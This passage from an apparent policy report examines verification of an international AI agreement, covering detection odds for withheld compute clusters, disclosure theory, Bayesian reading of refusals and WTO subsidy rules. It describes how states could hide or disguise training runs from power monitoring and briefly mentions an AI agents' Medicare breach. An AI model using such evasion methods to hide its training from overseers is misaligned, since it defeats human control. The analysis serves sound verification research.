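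B shouldn't rely on this for long. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes a more patient opponent that accepts monitoring but exploits any gap where the risk of detection is low. Such a state could build a harmless withheld cluster and wait to see whether B ever mentioned it.

**Extra inspections can still deter a violation when moving the work costs more than the violator would gain from it.** Suppose A gains 10 from a successful violation and loses 10 if it is caught. With ten inspections, A has a 42% chance of being caught if it stays at the five declared clusters, so staying is worth 0.58 × 10 − 0.42 × 10 = 1.6 on average. Moving cuts that chance to 10% and is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, minus the cost of the move. If the move costs 9, moving is worth −1, so A stays. If B then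 raises its inspections to 30, staying is worth −6.8. Both options now leave A worse off than complying, so A does best to comply.

A national security exception tends to make it easy to hide prohibited AI work. A country whose armed forces already run a cluster of 10,000 chips only has to interrupt the cluster's usual work for a month and use the chips for the prohibited work instead. Drafters could make this harder by limiting the total number of chips a state may withhold information about.

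A violator could also stay at a declared site and disguise the training run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested eight disguises against a power meter outside the operator's control. Only one often worked, and it greatly increased the computation needed for training. The power readings were simulated, so the results might differ in a real data centre.

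**Repeated checks make detection more likely.** If A cheats every year and outside monitoring has an independent 10% chance of detecting it each year, the chance of at least one detection over five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to audits of companies that handle personal data. In its example, an auditor has a 32% chance of finding a fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three. Kimpson and colleagues saw the effect over a much shorter period. The best disguise usually escaped a five-minute check but rarely escaped a full day of them.

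The 41% figure assumes that the chance of detection each year is independent of the other years. If B misses the violation because A's cluster is in a tunnel that no satellite can see, B will miss it every year, and its chance of detection after five years will still be 10%. In practice, the chance would probably be between 10% and 41%.

Limiting withheld capacity also gives B more chances to notice a single run. If A may withhold only 1,000 chips in total, it needs 289 days to reach the cap instead of 29. If B has an independent 10% chance of detecting the run every 29 days, it would catch the run 65% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because this calculation treats small and large clusters as equally visible, and small ones are harder to detect.

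### How much detection is enough, and by when

Detection also has to come early enough to matter. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group recommended provisional numbers to the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1977 for the probability of detection, how soon it should come, the amount of material that counts as significant, and the rate of false alarms. An AI agreement needs its own equivalents of these four numbers before anyone can judge whether a gap in the data is tolerable.

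In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much detection would deter cheating during an agreed pause in AI development. In his model, evidence of secret work arrives at a steady average rate of m findings a month, and the other country has w months in which a response would still help. The chance of at least one finding in that time is 1 − e^(−mw).

In Gan's main example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country. Cheating is worth 3.2 if undetected and 1.0 if caught in time. If the chance of being caught in time is 32%, cheating is worth about 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or 2.5, the same as complying. Any higher chance makes complying the better choice. With these values, the 42% detection rate at the declared clusters would deter A, but the 10% rate at the withheld ones would not, because cheating there would be worth 2.98.

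Gan chose these values for illustration and says some aren't based on evidence, so 32% isn't a suitable target for a treaty. Deterrence is also a weaker goal than certainty, since a country that cheated anyway at that threshold would still succeed 68% of the time.

The time left to respond shrinks as well. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up sooner. At the start of the pause, there are 12 months to respond to secret work by the country that is behind, and 0.032 findings a month are enough to deter it. After two years, there are 5.7 months to respond, and the same monitoring would have only a 17% chance of producing a finding in time. Gan calculates that the rate of findings would have to double to keep deterring that country, and neither side in his example would accept the burden this would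 impose. A right to withhold information could therefore leave enough detection when the parties sign but too little two years later, even if neither side withholds any more clusters.

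## Deciding what a refusal to disclose means

The detection calculations treated withheld information simply as missing. But if an agreement requires parties to flag their omissions, a verifier also learns that a party chose to withhold something, and that choice can be evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how often an innocent party would have made the same choice.

Economists encountered this problem in markets where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. In 1981, two economists argued that, under ideal conditions, buyers can learn everything a seller knows about its goods, even if the seller has no duty to disclose it. If the same were true between states, a right to withhold information would not harm verification.

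### Why silence can give a party away

Suppose four states have each trained one large model under an agreement that caps computation. Their runs used 20%, 80%, 95% and 105% of the cap, so one state has broken the agreement. Everyone knows these four figures, but each state knows only which one is its own. Each can prove its figure without expense or effort, and each wants the others to think its run was small.

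If all four stay silent, an observer can only assume the average, 75%, for each. The state at 20% does better by proving its figure. Once it has, the average for the other three rises to 93%, so the state at 80% gains by disclosing too, and so on:

| Runs of the states still silent | What observers assume about each | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 80%, 95%, 105% | 75% | The state at 20% |
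| 80%, 95%, 105% | 93% | The state at 80% |
| 95%, 105% | 100% | The state at 95% |
| 105% | 105% | Nobody |

The violator never discloses anything, but observers can identify it because every other state had a reason to speak.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made the argument with boxes of apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled but may not lie about it. If he writes that it holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because if it held seven he would have written seven and charged more. Similarly, if one of the four states announced only that it had stayed under the cap, observers would assume 95%, the worst figure that fits the statement. On this reasoning, compelling disclosure adds nothing to an agreement that already prevents lying.

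Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. Buyers show what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so he does best to disclose everything. In a second version of the model, buyers can take in only some of the data, so the salesman reports the most favourable items and buyers assume the rest are no better than the worst item he reported. Buyers aren't fooled, but they learn less than in the first version. An inspectorate with time to read the records of only ten clusters out of 100 should therefore choose the ten itself.

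### Where the conditions fail

The argument assumes that the buyer can check whatever the seller discloses, that disclosing costs nothing, and that everyone knows the seller has the information. All three assumptions are doubtful in a security agreement.

Grossman's seller can guarantee the weight of a diamond because the buyer can have it weighed and return it. Some claims are too vague to guarantee this way, such as Grossman's example of a doctor who calls himself the best in the world. A company's claim that its model is safe is also too vague unless the company gives test results. Milgrom points out a more serious difficulty. In his main model, the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which amounts to checking that a declaration is complete. If a party omits a whole cluster without saying so, the other parties see no refusal to interpret.

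Disclosure also harms a state, mostly through what a rival learns from it. Suppose each of the four states would dislike exposing its secrets as much as having observers overestimate its run by 10 percentage points. The states at 20% and 80% still disclose. The state at 95% would improve its reputation by only five points, so it stays silent, as does the violator. If the harm rises to 20 points, the state at 80% also stays silent, and two of the three silent states are then compliant.

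Robert Verrecchia analysed this case for company managers in 1983. Managers disclose news above some threshold and withhold the rest, and a higher cost of disclosure raises the threshold, as Richarson (2001) explains in *Discretionary Disclosure*. Verrecchia later found that the threshold falls when the information is more precise, because withholding precise information does a company more damage. This may not hold in security, where more precise data are often more sensitive too.

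Better outside information can make parties less forthcoming. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when disclosure is burdensome, such information can leave the recipient of the disclosures worse off. For example, a state that expects satellites to clear it of an unfair suspicion has less reason to take on the burden of clearing itself. Kartik and colleagues did not find this harm when the burden fell on concealment instead. This is an argument for making it burdensome to withhold information, perhaps by requiring a written reason.

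The third condition fails when a party might not have the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news whose release would not hurt the business, such as earnings forecasts. One answer is that shareholders can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. If a test shows the product is bad, the seller says nothing, and buyers have to consider that the test may have been inconclusive.

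AI developers can be in the same position of not knowing, as OpenAI may have been in the weeks before it recorded the Medicare breach. A company could also stay ignorant on purpose by not searching its agents' records. If searches were compulsory, it would have less excuse for not knowing, so a verifier could infer more from its silence.

These models explain why parties withhold information, but they can't predict how often a particular government will do it, so a verifier has to get that rate from another source. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) describes the field as a mixture of highly stylised models, each covering a small piece of the problem, with no central theory.

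### How people treated silence in an experiment

Even when all three conditions hold, people may not be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could either show it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

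In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should show it, and receivers should guess 1 whenever they see nothing. In practice, senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, largely because of what they expected receivers to guess. Those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback.

This rewards secrecy. Suppose senders withhold every 1 and 2 and show the rest, so the average withheld number is 1.5. If receivers guess that a withheld number is 2, a sender with a 1 gains by staying silent, and a sender with a 2 loses nothing.

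Feedback might have corrected the receivers in the experiment, but inspectors rarely get it, because when a state withholds a figure, usually nobody tells them later what it was. However, the players had no history of hostility. Rival governments may make the opposite mistake and assume the worst, as Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to do. The experiment can't show which error is more likely in a treaty, so a verifier should calculate what a refusal implies instead of relying on instinct.

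### Calculating what a refusal implies

Suppose that 10% of parties violate an agreement and that 90% of violators refuse a particular request for information. Out of 1,000 parties, 100 are violators, and 90 of them refuse. The meaning of a refusal then depends on how many of the 900 compliant parties also refuse:

| Share of compliant parties that refuse | Refusals by compliant parties | Refusals by violators | Chance that a refusing party is a violator |
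|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 67% |
| 30% | 270 | 90 | 25% |
| 70% | 630 | 90 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 810 | 90 | 10% |

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If h is the share of compliant parties that refuse, then

P(violation, given a refusal) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × h).

In the last row, compliant parties refuse as often as violators do, so a refusal leaves the probability at 10%.

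What a refusal means also depends on how common violations are. If 1% of parties violate the agreement, a refusal in the top row raises the probability that a party is a violator to only 15%. When violations are this rare, a verifier who treats every unusual refusal as proof will usually be wrong.

The Arms Trade Treaty gives a rough estimate of h under a broad exception. Among members that are neither least developed countries nor small island states, 42 published a report covering 2024, and 15 of those (36%) said they had left something out. The treaty doesn't limit quantities, so few of these states can have been hiding a breach of such a limit. With h at 36% and the other numbers unchanged, a refusal raises the probability of a violation from 10% to 22%. But the 36% counts states that omitted anything from their reports, so the rate for a single item would be lower.

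### What this means for drafting

A refusal to disclose is more informative when the permitted grounds for refusing are narrow. Many compliant parties will use an exception that covers all "sensitive information", so a refusal under it will mean little. If the exception covers only a few items whose disclosure would do a specific harm, compliant parties have fewer occasions to refuse, and a refusal to disclose anything else stands out. As with other strict terms, though, fewer parties may sign.

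The verifier should estimate the refusal rate separately for each item and each ground for refusing, because a violator that moves its work to an exempt site can cite the same ground as everyone else there. Nearly every AI company keeps its model's design secret, so refusing to share it is no sign of cheating. A refusal to give a chip count would be much more suspicious if most other parties had given theirs.

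Some honest parties routinely withhold information so that a refusal never reveals anything. The US Navy, for instance, has long declined to say whether a particular ship carries nuclear weapons, even when it carries none. Sweden left its missile exports blank in the UN Register for decades, so readers could infer little about a given year's exports from another blank. They could have inferred more if a state that had always given the number left it blank. Verifiers should therefore keep each party's past answers and look for changes.

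Several refusals from one party are also weaker evidence of a violation when they share a reason. In the 30% row, violators refuse three times as often as compliant parties, so two refusals for unrelated reasons would raise the probability of a violation to 50%. But a secretive defence ministry may refuse both requests for the same reason, and then the second refusal adds almost no evidence.

An agreement between two states has too few parties to measure any of these rates. Each state has to estimate them by judgment, and will suspect the other of choosing numbers that suit its case. The states could reduce these disputes by listing, before they sign, the refusals they would regard as normal.

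### Disclosure that depends on the other side's commitments

Inspections can help an attacker, as Coe and Vaynman described, and this danger can also keep a state from proving something in its favour. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt an example in which two countries dispute territory. The first offers a split, and the second must accept it or fight. The second country's army may be strong or weak, and either way it has a vulnerability in one of two places. Inspectors could confirm that the army is strong, which would justify a better offer, but they would also find the vulnerability.

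Suppose the first country gains 4 from a surprise attack on the right place and loses 6 from an attack on the wrong one. Before an inspection, it has an even chance of choosing the right place, so an attack is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 on average and it holds back. After an inspection, it knows where to attack, and an attack is worth 4. The strong country therefore refuses inspectors. If the first country thinks the other is likely enough to be weak, it makes a low offer, and the two go to war although both would have preferred a settlement based on the strong country's actual strength.

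Silence doesn't indicate weakness here, and Grossman and Milgrom's argument fails even though disclosure is verifiable. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a related problem, in which a party doesn't want the other side to know everything about it. In some outcomes the party ends up worse off than if it had no way to prove anything. So a new technology that lets states prove compliance could hurt an honest state that has good reason not to use it, because others may start to ask why it doesn't.

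DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each player chooses a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other players' devices before it acts. The device reveals its owner's secret only to players whose devices contain the agreed commitments. If every device contains them, the players share their information and carry out the agreed actions. If one player's device differs, the others keep their secrets from that player and punish it. In the example, the second country would admit inspectors only if the first had bound itself to make an offer that reflected the army's true strength and not to attack the weak point.

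They prove that such devices can support, without a mediator to hold the players' secrets, any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could expect while the others were punishing it. These include every efficient outcome, where nobody can gain without someone else losing.

However, the result requires that players can read one another's commitments and cannot break their own. The information must also be verifiable, and the other players must be able to punish one that deviates without revealing their secrets to it. DiGiovanni and Clifton present the result as an upper limit on what cooperation could achieve and say that current systems lack these abilities. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. For a government, the code that guides its decisions may be as secret as the data it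 wants to protect.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that if neither player's program can detect when the other player has departed from the agreed program, conditional programs achieve nothing beyond what the players could do without them. A promise to disclose if the other side keeps its word is therefore useful only if someone can check whether the other side has kept it.

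States can still use a simpler version. Two governments could each deposit a sealed list of clusters with a secretariat, which would release both lists only after inspectors had checked a sample of each. Neither government would then disclose its list without receiving the other's. This would not stop either government from using the other's list to plan an attack, so it suits data that is valuable mainly as something to trade.

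### Punishing honest secrecy

Some legal systems let a tribunal draw an adverse inference, a conclusion against a party based on its refusal to provide information. This can be risky. In the figures above, when 5% of compliant parties refuse, one in three refusals comes from a compliant party. When 30% refuse, three in four refusals do. If punishing a compliant party does three times as much harm as letting a violator escape, a verifier should be at least 75% sure of a violation before punishing a party, and a refusal does not provide that much certainty in any row of the table.

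A party may refuse to disclose information for reasons other than hiding a violation. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s partly to protect Saddam Hussein, but the United States and Britain counted that record among their reasons to believe it still had forbidden weapons. They invaded in 2003 and found no active weapons programme. Automatically punishing refusals could also drive honest states out of the agreement if their secrets would be dangerous to reveal.

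A verifier can respond to a refusal by offering the party a way to show compliance that doesn't reveal its secret. In the 30% row, 90 violators and 270 compliant parties refuse the first request. Suppose 90% of the compliant parties accept the alternative and pass, while 90% of the violators decline it or fail. Then 81 violators and 27 compliant parties still haven't shown compliance, so a party in this group has a 75% chance of being a violator. Among the 252 parties that pass, the chance is under 4%.

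The second refusal is stronger evidence of a violation than the first because the party can no longer cite the secret as its reason. This holds only if the alternative protects the secret. If it exposes nearly as much as the original request and 90% of the compliant parties decline it too, 243 of them remain alongside the 81 violators, and the probability that a remaining party is a violator is still 25%.

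## How trade treaties handle missing and refused information

A refusal to disclose seldom proves a violation, but officials sometimes have to decide a case without the missing facts. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets common trade rules for its 166 members, has dealt with this since 1995. It requires governments to report their subsidies, gives its dispute panels some power to act when a party refuses to provide information, and lets national authorities use other figures when a company withholds its own.

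### The duty to report subsidies

Article 25 of the WTO's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures requires each member to report every "specific" subsidy, meaning one that favours particular companies, industries or regions. The report, called a notification, must give the amount, purpose and duration of each subsidy, with enough statistics for other members to judge its effect on trade. A member with nothing to report must say so, so a member that files nothing has always failed to meet its obligation. Reporting a subsidy is not an admission that it breaks the rules.

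Members file full notifications every two years, and the latest were due on 30 June 2025. Sixteen months later, 73 members had filed and 93 had not, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). The share that filed has fallen from 77% for 1995 to 44% for 2025. Late filing probably explains part of the decline, as with the arms trade reports, and the WTO has also admitted many poorer countries since 1995. But many notifications are still missing years later. In October 2016, 57 members had not filed their notifications for 2011 (Steel Market Update, 2016).

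Some governments lack the staff to find all their subsidies. The WTO's secretariat offers to help them identify programmes and draft the notification, yet only nine of the 33 members it invited to a training session in November 2026 had accepted. Either capacity isn't the main obstacle for the others, or their officials are too busy even to attend.

The problem is older than the WTO. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on which the WTO builds, also called for subsidy reports, and its members set their first deadline in August 1950. By the following January, 11 governments had reported subsidies, while most of the rest had said they had none or not replied, according to Gulotty's *WTO Subsidy Disciplines* (2022). Gulotty suggests that governments have reasons to obscure subsidies even when no international rule applies. A subsidy can quietly prevent layoffs in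 an industry that is losing to imports, whereas open compensation would show voters that people had lost their jobs because of trade. So a government may leave a programme out of its notification mainly to hide it from its own public.

### What large economies leave out

The U.S. Department of Commerce, an agency of a rival government, gives the most detailed account of China's omissions in its *2025 Annual Subsidy Enforcement Report to Congress* (2025). China joined the WTO in 2001 but did not notify its subsidies until 2006. Its first three notifications listed no provincial or local programmes and left out central government support for steel, aluminium and ocean fishing. In 2016 it notified some local programmes, most of which had already ended. Its 2019 notification was the fullest, with about 500 programmes, including at least two from every province, but the next, in 2023, listed just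 over 150.

The Commerce Department also complains that China's notifications include many minor or irrelevant programmes, such as social welfare schemes, but omit major industrial subsidies. A long declaration can therefore be very incomplete, and a verifier who counts entries will misjudge it.

The United States has an interest in this dispute, and China in turn accuses it of unlawfully subsidising its chip and clean energy industries. But the WTO's secretariat, which has no such interest, also found China's notifications too incomplete to show its support programmes clearly, according to AJOT's *WTO cites lack of transparency on China industrial subsidies*. India, another large exporter, notified only three programmes in the decade before 2011.

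Much of the missing information is public elsewhere. VoxEU's *Subsidies and market access* describes an inventory of 18,137 corporate subsidies in China, the European Union and the United States, which researchers compiled using the Global Trade Alert database. Because WTO notifications are widely doubted, the researchers relied on official sources inside each economy for all but 0.3% of the entries. As with arms exports, an omission from an international report is therefore weak evidence that a government considers the information secret. The inventory can't show how much governments also keep out of their domestic publications.

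### Reporting another member's subsidies

Under Article 25.8, a member may ask another in writing about a subsidy, or ask why it didn't notify one. Article 25.9 requires an answer "as quickly as possible and in a comprehensive manner". If a member still doesn't notify the subsidy, Article 25.10 lets the other member bring it to the WTO's subsidies committee. This counter-notification puts the subsidy on record but carries no penalty.

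The United States made its first counter-notifications against China and India on 6 October 2011. They covered nearly 200 Chinese programmes and 50 Indian ones, according to USTR's *United States Details China and India Subsidy Programs in Submission to WTO* (2011), an announcement by the Office of the US Trade Representative. American officials had found the Chinese programmes through an investigation of green technology policy, three earlier WTO disputes and inquiries into subsidised imports. Three more filings on China followed:

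| Year | What the United States filed | What China notified afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Nearly 200 programmes | Subsidies from 2005 to 2008, later the same year |
| 2014 | Over 100 more | Central government subsidies from 2009 to 2014, in October 2015 |
| 2015 | Support for "strategic and emerging industries" | Its first local programmes, in July 2016 |
| 2016 | Fishing subsidies | Central and local programmes in 2018, with fishing still under-reported |

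The second filing appears in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Subsidies Enforcement*, the third in U.S. Department of Commerce (2016), and the fourth in that report's successor. By the fourth filing, the United States had counter-notified more than 400 Chinese measures, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2017).

China's second notification came five years after its first, and within three months of the first American filing. This suggests that the pressure had some effect, although China may already have been preparing the notification. Litigation seems to have done more to change the subsidies themselves. In 2015 the United States started a WTO dispute over a Chinese export programme called the Demonstration Bases, and in April 2016 China agreed to dismantle it. That July, China notified local programmes, many of which it had also ended after the United States challenged them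 in disputes.

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, China is the only member that refuses to answer any question about a programme missing from its own notifications. This refusal weakens counter-notification. The United States and seven other members proposed a rule that would require an answer, but China and Russia have opposed it.

Attempts to add deadlines have also stalled. The United States proposed fixed deadlines in 2011, then softened the plan several times. China, India and Russia objected to one version in 2023. The 2024 version asked members only to make their best efforts to answer questions within 90 days and follow-up questions within 60. The committee works by consensus, so a member that benefits from delay can block any deadline. Drafters of an AI agreement should put deadlines for answers in the original text, and apply them to questions about undeclared sites as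 well as declared ones.

Questions can help resolve trade complaints even without penalties. Between 1995 and May 2026, WTO members raised 241 complaints about one another's trade measures in the Council for Trade in Goods, and the complaining governments have reported 85 of them as fully or partly resolved (WTO, *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns*, 2026). The true number may be higher because some governments never reported the outcome, but talks elsewhere may have settled some of the 85.

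### The security exception for information

The GATT lets a government keep some information from everyone. Under Article XXI(a), no member has to furnish "information the disclosure of which it considers contrary to its essential security interests". Article XXI(b), which covers actions such as a trade embargo, also uses the words "it considers", but it protects only actions that relate to nuclear materials, relate to arms and military supplies, or are taken in wartime or another emergency in international relations. Article XXI(a) has no such list, so a government could invoke it in peacetime to withhold information about an ordinary commercial product.

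The United States has long argued that no WTO panel may review any use of the security exception in Article XXI, and the USTR calls any other reading an unacceptable limit on national sovereignty. The United States has used this argument to defend a rule in its electric vehicle tax credit that excludes cars with suppliers that US law classes as foreign entities of concern. USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2025) describes the rule as based on national security. Even so, USTR's *United States Second Written Submission* (2025) told the panel that the United States had made information about its use of the exception available.

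Panels have held that they can review a country's use of the security exception for actions. In 2019, a panel on Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit decided for itself whether an emergency existed. Russia had described the emergency only indirectly, but the panel identified it from public facts and ruled in Russia's favour. In 2022, other panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no emergency of the required kind.

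No panel appears to have ruled on a refusal that relied on Article XXI(a). The closest precedent dates from 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls. The United States invoked the security exception and declined to name the goods it considered most strategic. The other GATT members rejected the complaint but didn't define the exception's limits. In 1982 they decided that governments should tell one another about trade measures they took for security reasons "to the fullest extent possible", still subject to Article XXI(a).

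Article XXI(a) leaves open what happens after a valid refusal. On one reading, the exception only frees a government from handing over the information, so a panel may still rule against it if the remaining evidence supports that. On another, a panel that holds the refusal against the government is punishing it for using a right. A drafter can settle the question by adding a sentence that requires a party withholding information for security reasons to show compliance by other means. Without such a sentence, an AI agreement that copied the wording of Article XXI(a) would let a party withhold nearly anything about a large cluster and leave the consequences unclear.

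### Adverse inferences in disputes

The leading case on refused information began when Brazil accused Canada of subsidising exports of regional jets. The panel asked Canada for details of how a government agency had financed a sale to the American airline ASA. Canada refused because it thought the panel's procedures for protecting business secrets were too weak. The panel drew no adverse inference and found that Brazil had not proved its claim about the financing.

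The Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, ruled on the case in August 1999. Under WTO rules, a member "should respond promptly and fully" to a panel's request for information, and the Appellate Body read "should" as a duty. This duty applies whether or not the other side has already made a convincing case. The Appellate Body also ruled that panels may draw inferences from a refusal, along with the other facts. It said it might well have concluded that the missing details would have hurt Canada's defence, but it left the panel's decision in place because panels have discretion over such inferences.

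The Appellate Body therefore accepted Brazil's legal principle but didn't overturn the panel's decision to draw no inference. In 2000, when the United States refused to give a panel confidential data about its wheat gluten industry, the Appellate Body criticised the refusal but again let the panel's decision to draw no inference stand. It said that a party appealing on this ground must identify the facts that support an inference, state what the panel should have inferred and explain why the failure to do so was a legal error. That is difficult when the other side has withheld the most useful facts.

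Annex V of the subsidies agreement gives panels a firmer instruction when a subsidy has allegedly done serious harm to another member's trade. It sets up a fact-finding process of about 60 days with a facilitator. If a party doesn't cooperate, the panel may complete the record from the best information available, and it "should" draw adverse inferences. Before doing either, it must consider the facilitator's advice on whether the requests were reasonable and how hard the parties tried to meet them, which protects a party that refused an excessive request.

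A member could once block the process by refusing to begin it, as the United States did when the European Union challenged American support for Boeing. In 2012 the Appellate Body held that the process starts automatically when a member asks for it and the WTO sets up a panel. An AI agreement should explicitly provide for the same automatic start, since a party that expects to refuse questions also has a reason to prevent anyone from asking them.

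Panels have the authority to draw adverse inferences but have done so sparingly. They generally want other evidence that supports the same conclusion, and a wrong inference means finding a government in violation because it kept information secret. Grossman's theory predicts that buyers will assume the worst about anything a seller conceals, but a tribunal has to give reasons that the losing side can challenge.

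### Deciding on the facts available

National authorities have been much less reluctant. After an investigation, an importing country may impose extra duties on foreign goods that injure a domestic industry because they are subsidised or exported below their normal price. The investigators need figures that only the foreign companies and their government have. If those parties refuse to provide them, the investigators may use the "facts available", such as public data or the figures in the domestic industry's complaint.

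The EU's 2024 duties on Chinese electric cars show how much withholding information can cost a company. BYD, which the EU investigated individually, got a duty of 17%. Companies that cooperated but weren't investigated individually got 20.7%. SAIC got 35.3%, the rate for companies that did not cooperate. The European Commission said SAIC had not cooperated sufficiently, while SAIC objected that investigators had asked for commercial secrets, including the chemical formulas of batteries. Part of the gap may reflect larger subsidies to SAIC, but outsiders can't work out how much without the missing information.

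Investigators must follow a set procedure before they replace a figure. They must tell the parties what information they need and allow at least 30 days to answer a questionnaire. In anti-dumping cases, which concern unusually low prices, they must also warn the parties what will happen if they don't answer. If investigators reject an answer, they must say why and let the party respond. They must use secondary sources with care, check them against independent ones where they can, and disclose the essential facts before the final decision. Even the request for information can cause disputes. In China's challenge to the EU's electric car duties, the panel asked whether investigators could rely on the exporting country's government to pass on their request. The United States said they could in *U.S. Responses to Panel Questions to Third Parties* (USTR, 2026).

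The Appellate Body set further limits:

- In 2001 it ruled that the United States could not reject a figure from Japanese steelmakers merely because they had missed the deadline. Investigators had to consider whether the figure had still arrived within a reasonable time.
- In 2005 it ruled that Mexico could not use facts available against American rice exporters it had never notified of the information it needed.
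- In 2014, in a case about Indian steel, it held that the facts chosen must reasonably replace the missing information. Investigators may take a refusal to cooperate into account but may not pick harsh figures just to punish it.

Exporting countries complain, with some evidence, that importing states abuse this power. The investigators work for the government that benefits from a high duty. Since 2015, American law has let the Commerce Department choose the highest available rate without showing that it matches the exporter's real situation. The department calls this method "adverse facts available" and wrote its current version into its regulations in 2024. In January 2021, a WTO panel found that the United States had broken the rules in several cases against Korean steel and electrical transformers, but it rejected Korea's claim that the misuse was a general unwritten policy. The United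 States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members because the United States had blocked new appointments, so the ruling never took effect.

The method must be somewhat harsh to work. Suppose three exporters deserve duties of 5%, 20% and 60%. If investigators replace a withheld figure with the average, about 28%, the third exporter lowers its duty by 32 percentage points by refusing to answer. If they use 60%, nobody gains by refusing, but the first exporter may pay 12 times what it should because it lost its records or wanted to protect a secret. The Appellate Body's limits protect the first exporter and American practice deters the third, but no replacement figure does both when investigators can't tell the exporters apart.

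### What an AI agreement can borrow

These tools rely on conditions that an AI agreement may lack, such as competitors having their own data. A steelmaker knows what steel costs to produce and can tell its government when a rival's price looks impossible. AI companies know less about each other's training runs, although chip makers and cloud providers know where much of the hardware went. Even in trade, companies don't always speak up. Gulotty cites the legal scholar Petros Mavroidis and the economist André Sapir, who point out that foreign investors may tolerate protectionist policies rather than lose business in the country.

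There is also usually time to remedy the harm from a subsidy. The United States began its case against European support for Airbus in October 2004, and almost 15 years later a WTO arbitrator allowed it to impose up to $7.5 billion a year in countermeasures. Boeing lost sales in the meantime, but both companies survived and the two sides later suspended the dispute. But the cluster in the earlier example would reach its computation cap in 29 days, and retaliation afterwards can't remove the trained model. If the model is dangerous enough, money can't compensate for the damage either.

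**The duty to report "nothing" can apply unchanged to an AI agreement.** A party with no covered clusters should have to say so, so that it can't later explain an omission as a misunderstanding. The WTO's low filing rate suggests that the duty needs reminders and consequences, but an AI agreement would have far fewer parties to follow up with.

**Counter-notification can be adapted to an AI agreement.** One government could name a suspected cluster, and the other would have to confirm, deny or explain it by a deadline. The main difficulty is that naming a cluster may expose a spy or a satellite's capability, and the other side can learn from omissions which clusters remain hidden. The American subsidy filings gave China similar information, but at little risk to anyone's life. A government would probably file only what it had learned from sources it was willing to expose, so an AI agreement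 should use the filings to prompt questions and never treat them as a full list.

**The "facts available" rule can carry over to quantities.** Suppose an agreement limits each party's total number of chips, and sales records show that one party received between 150,000 and 200,000. If it refuses to give a count, the other could treat it as having 200,000. A party with 160,000 then has a reason to prove the lower number, and the parties can correct a wrong estimate at the next count. But a party that has smuggled in enough chips to reach 230,000 would rather refuse, so the rule works only when the outside evidence gives a reliable upper limit. The EU's AI Act already uses a related presumption, treating a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as having high-impact capabilities unless the developer shows otherwise. Rivals should agree on the formula for the estimate before they sign, because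 each would otherwise be tempted to inflate the other's number, as importing states are tempted to inflate duties.

The method doesn't work for deciding whether a forbidden training run took place, because there is no range of figures to choose from and assuming the worst amounts to an accusation. An importing country that sets a duty too high can refund the money, but a false accusation between nuclear powers could end the agreement, or lead one of them to start the kind of programme it suspects the other of running.

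**Whether adverse inferences work depends on who draws them.** A domestic regulator can draw them against an AI company, as a trade authority does, because the company can appeal to a court that both sides must obey. The United States and China have no such court for AI. If each draws its own inferences, it will interpret a refusal as confirming what it already believed. A neutral facilitator on the Annex V model could still help by stating whether a request was reasonable and whether the party had made a real effort to answer it. Both governments might accept those findings from an outsider even if neither would let one rule on a violation.

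## Replacing withheld information with other evidence

A trade investigator who lacks a company's figures can use an estimate instead. Arms control verifiers have more often looked for other evidence they could use to answer the same question without exposing the secret. The United States and the Soviet Union began doing this more than 50 years ago, and researchers are now designing similar methods for AI.

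### Counting missiles without declarations

SALT I, the first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles, didn't require either side to declare what it had. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972, freezing their numbers of missile launchers for five years without admitting inspectors. Each checked the other with its own satellites, radars and listening posts, which the treaty called "national technical means". Soviet delegates were so reluctant to give figures that the talks relied largely on American estimates of Soviet forces.

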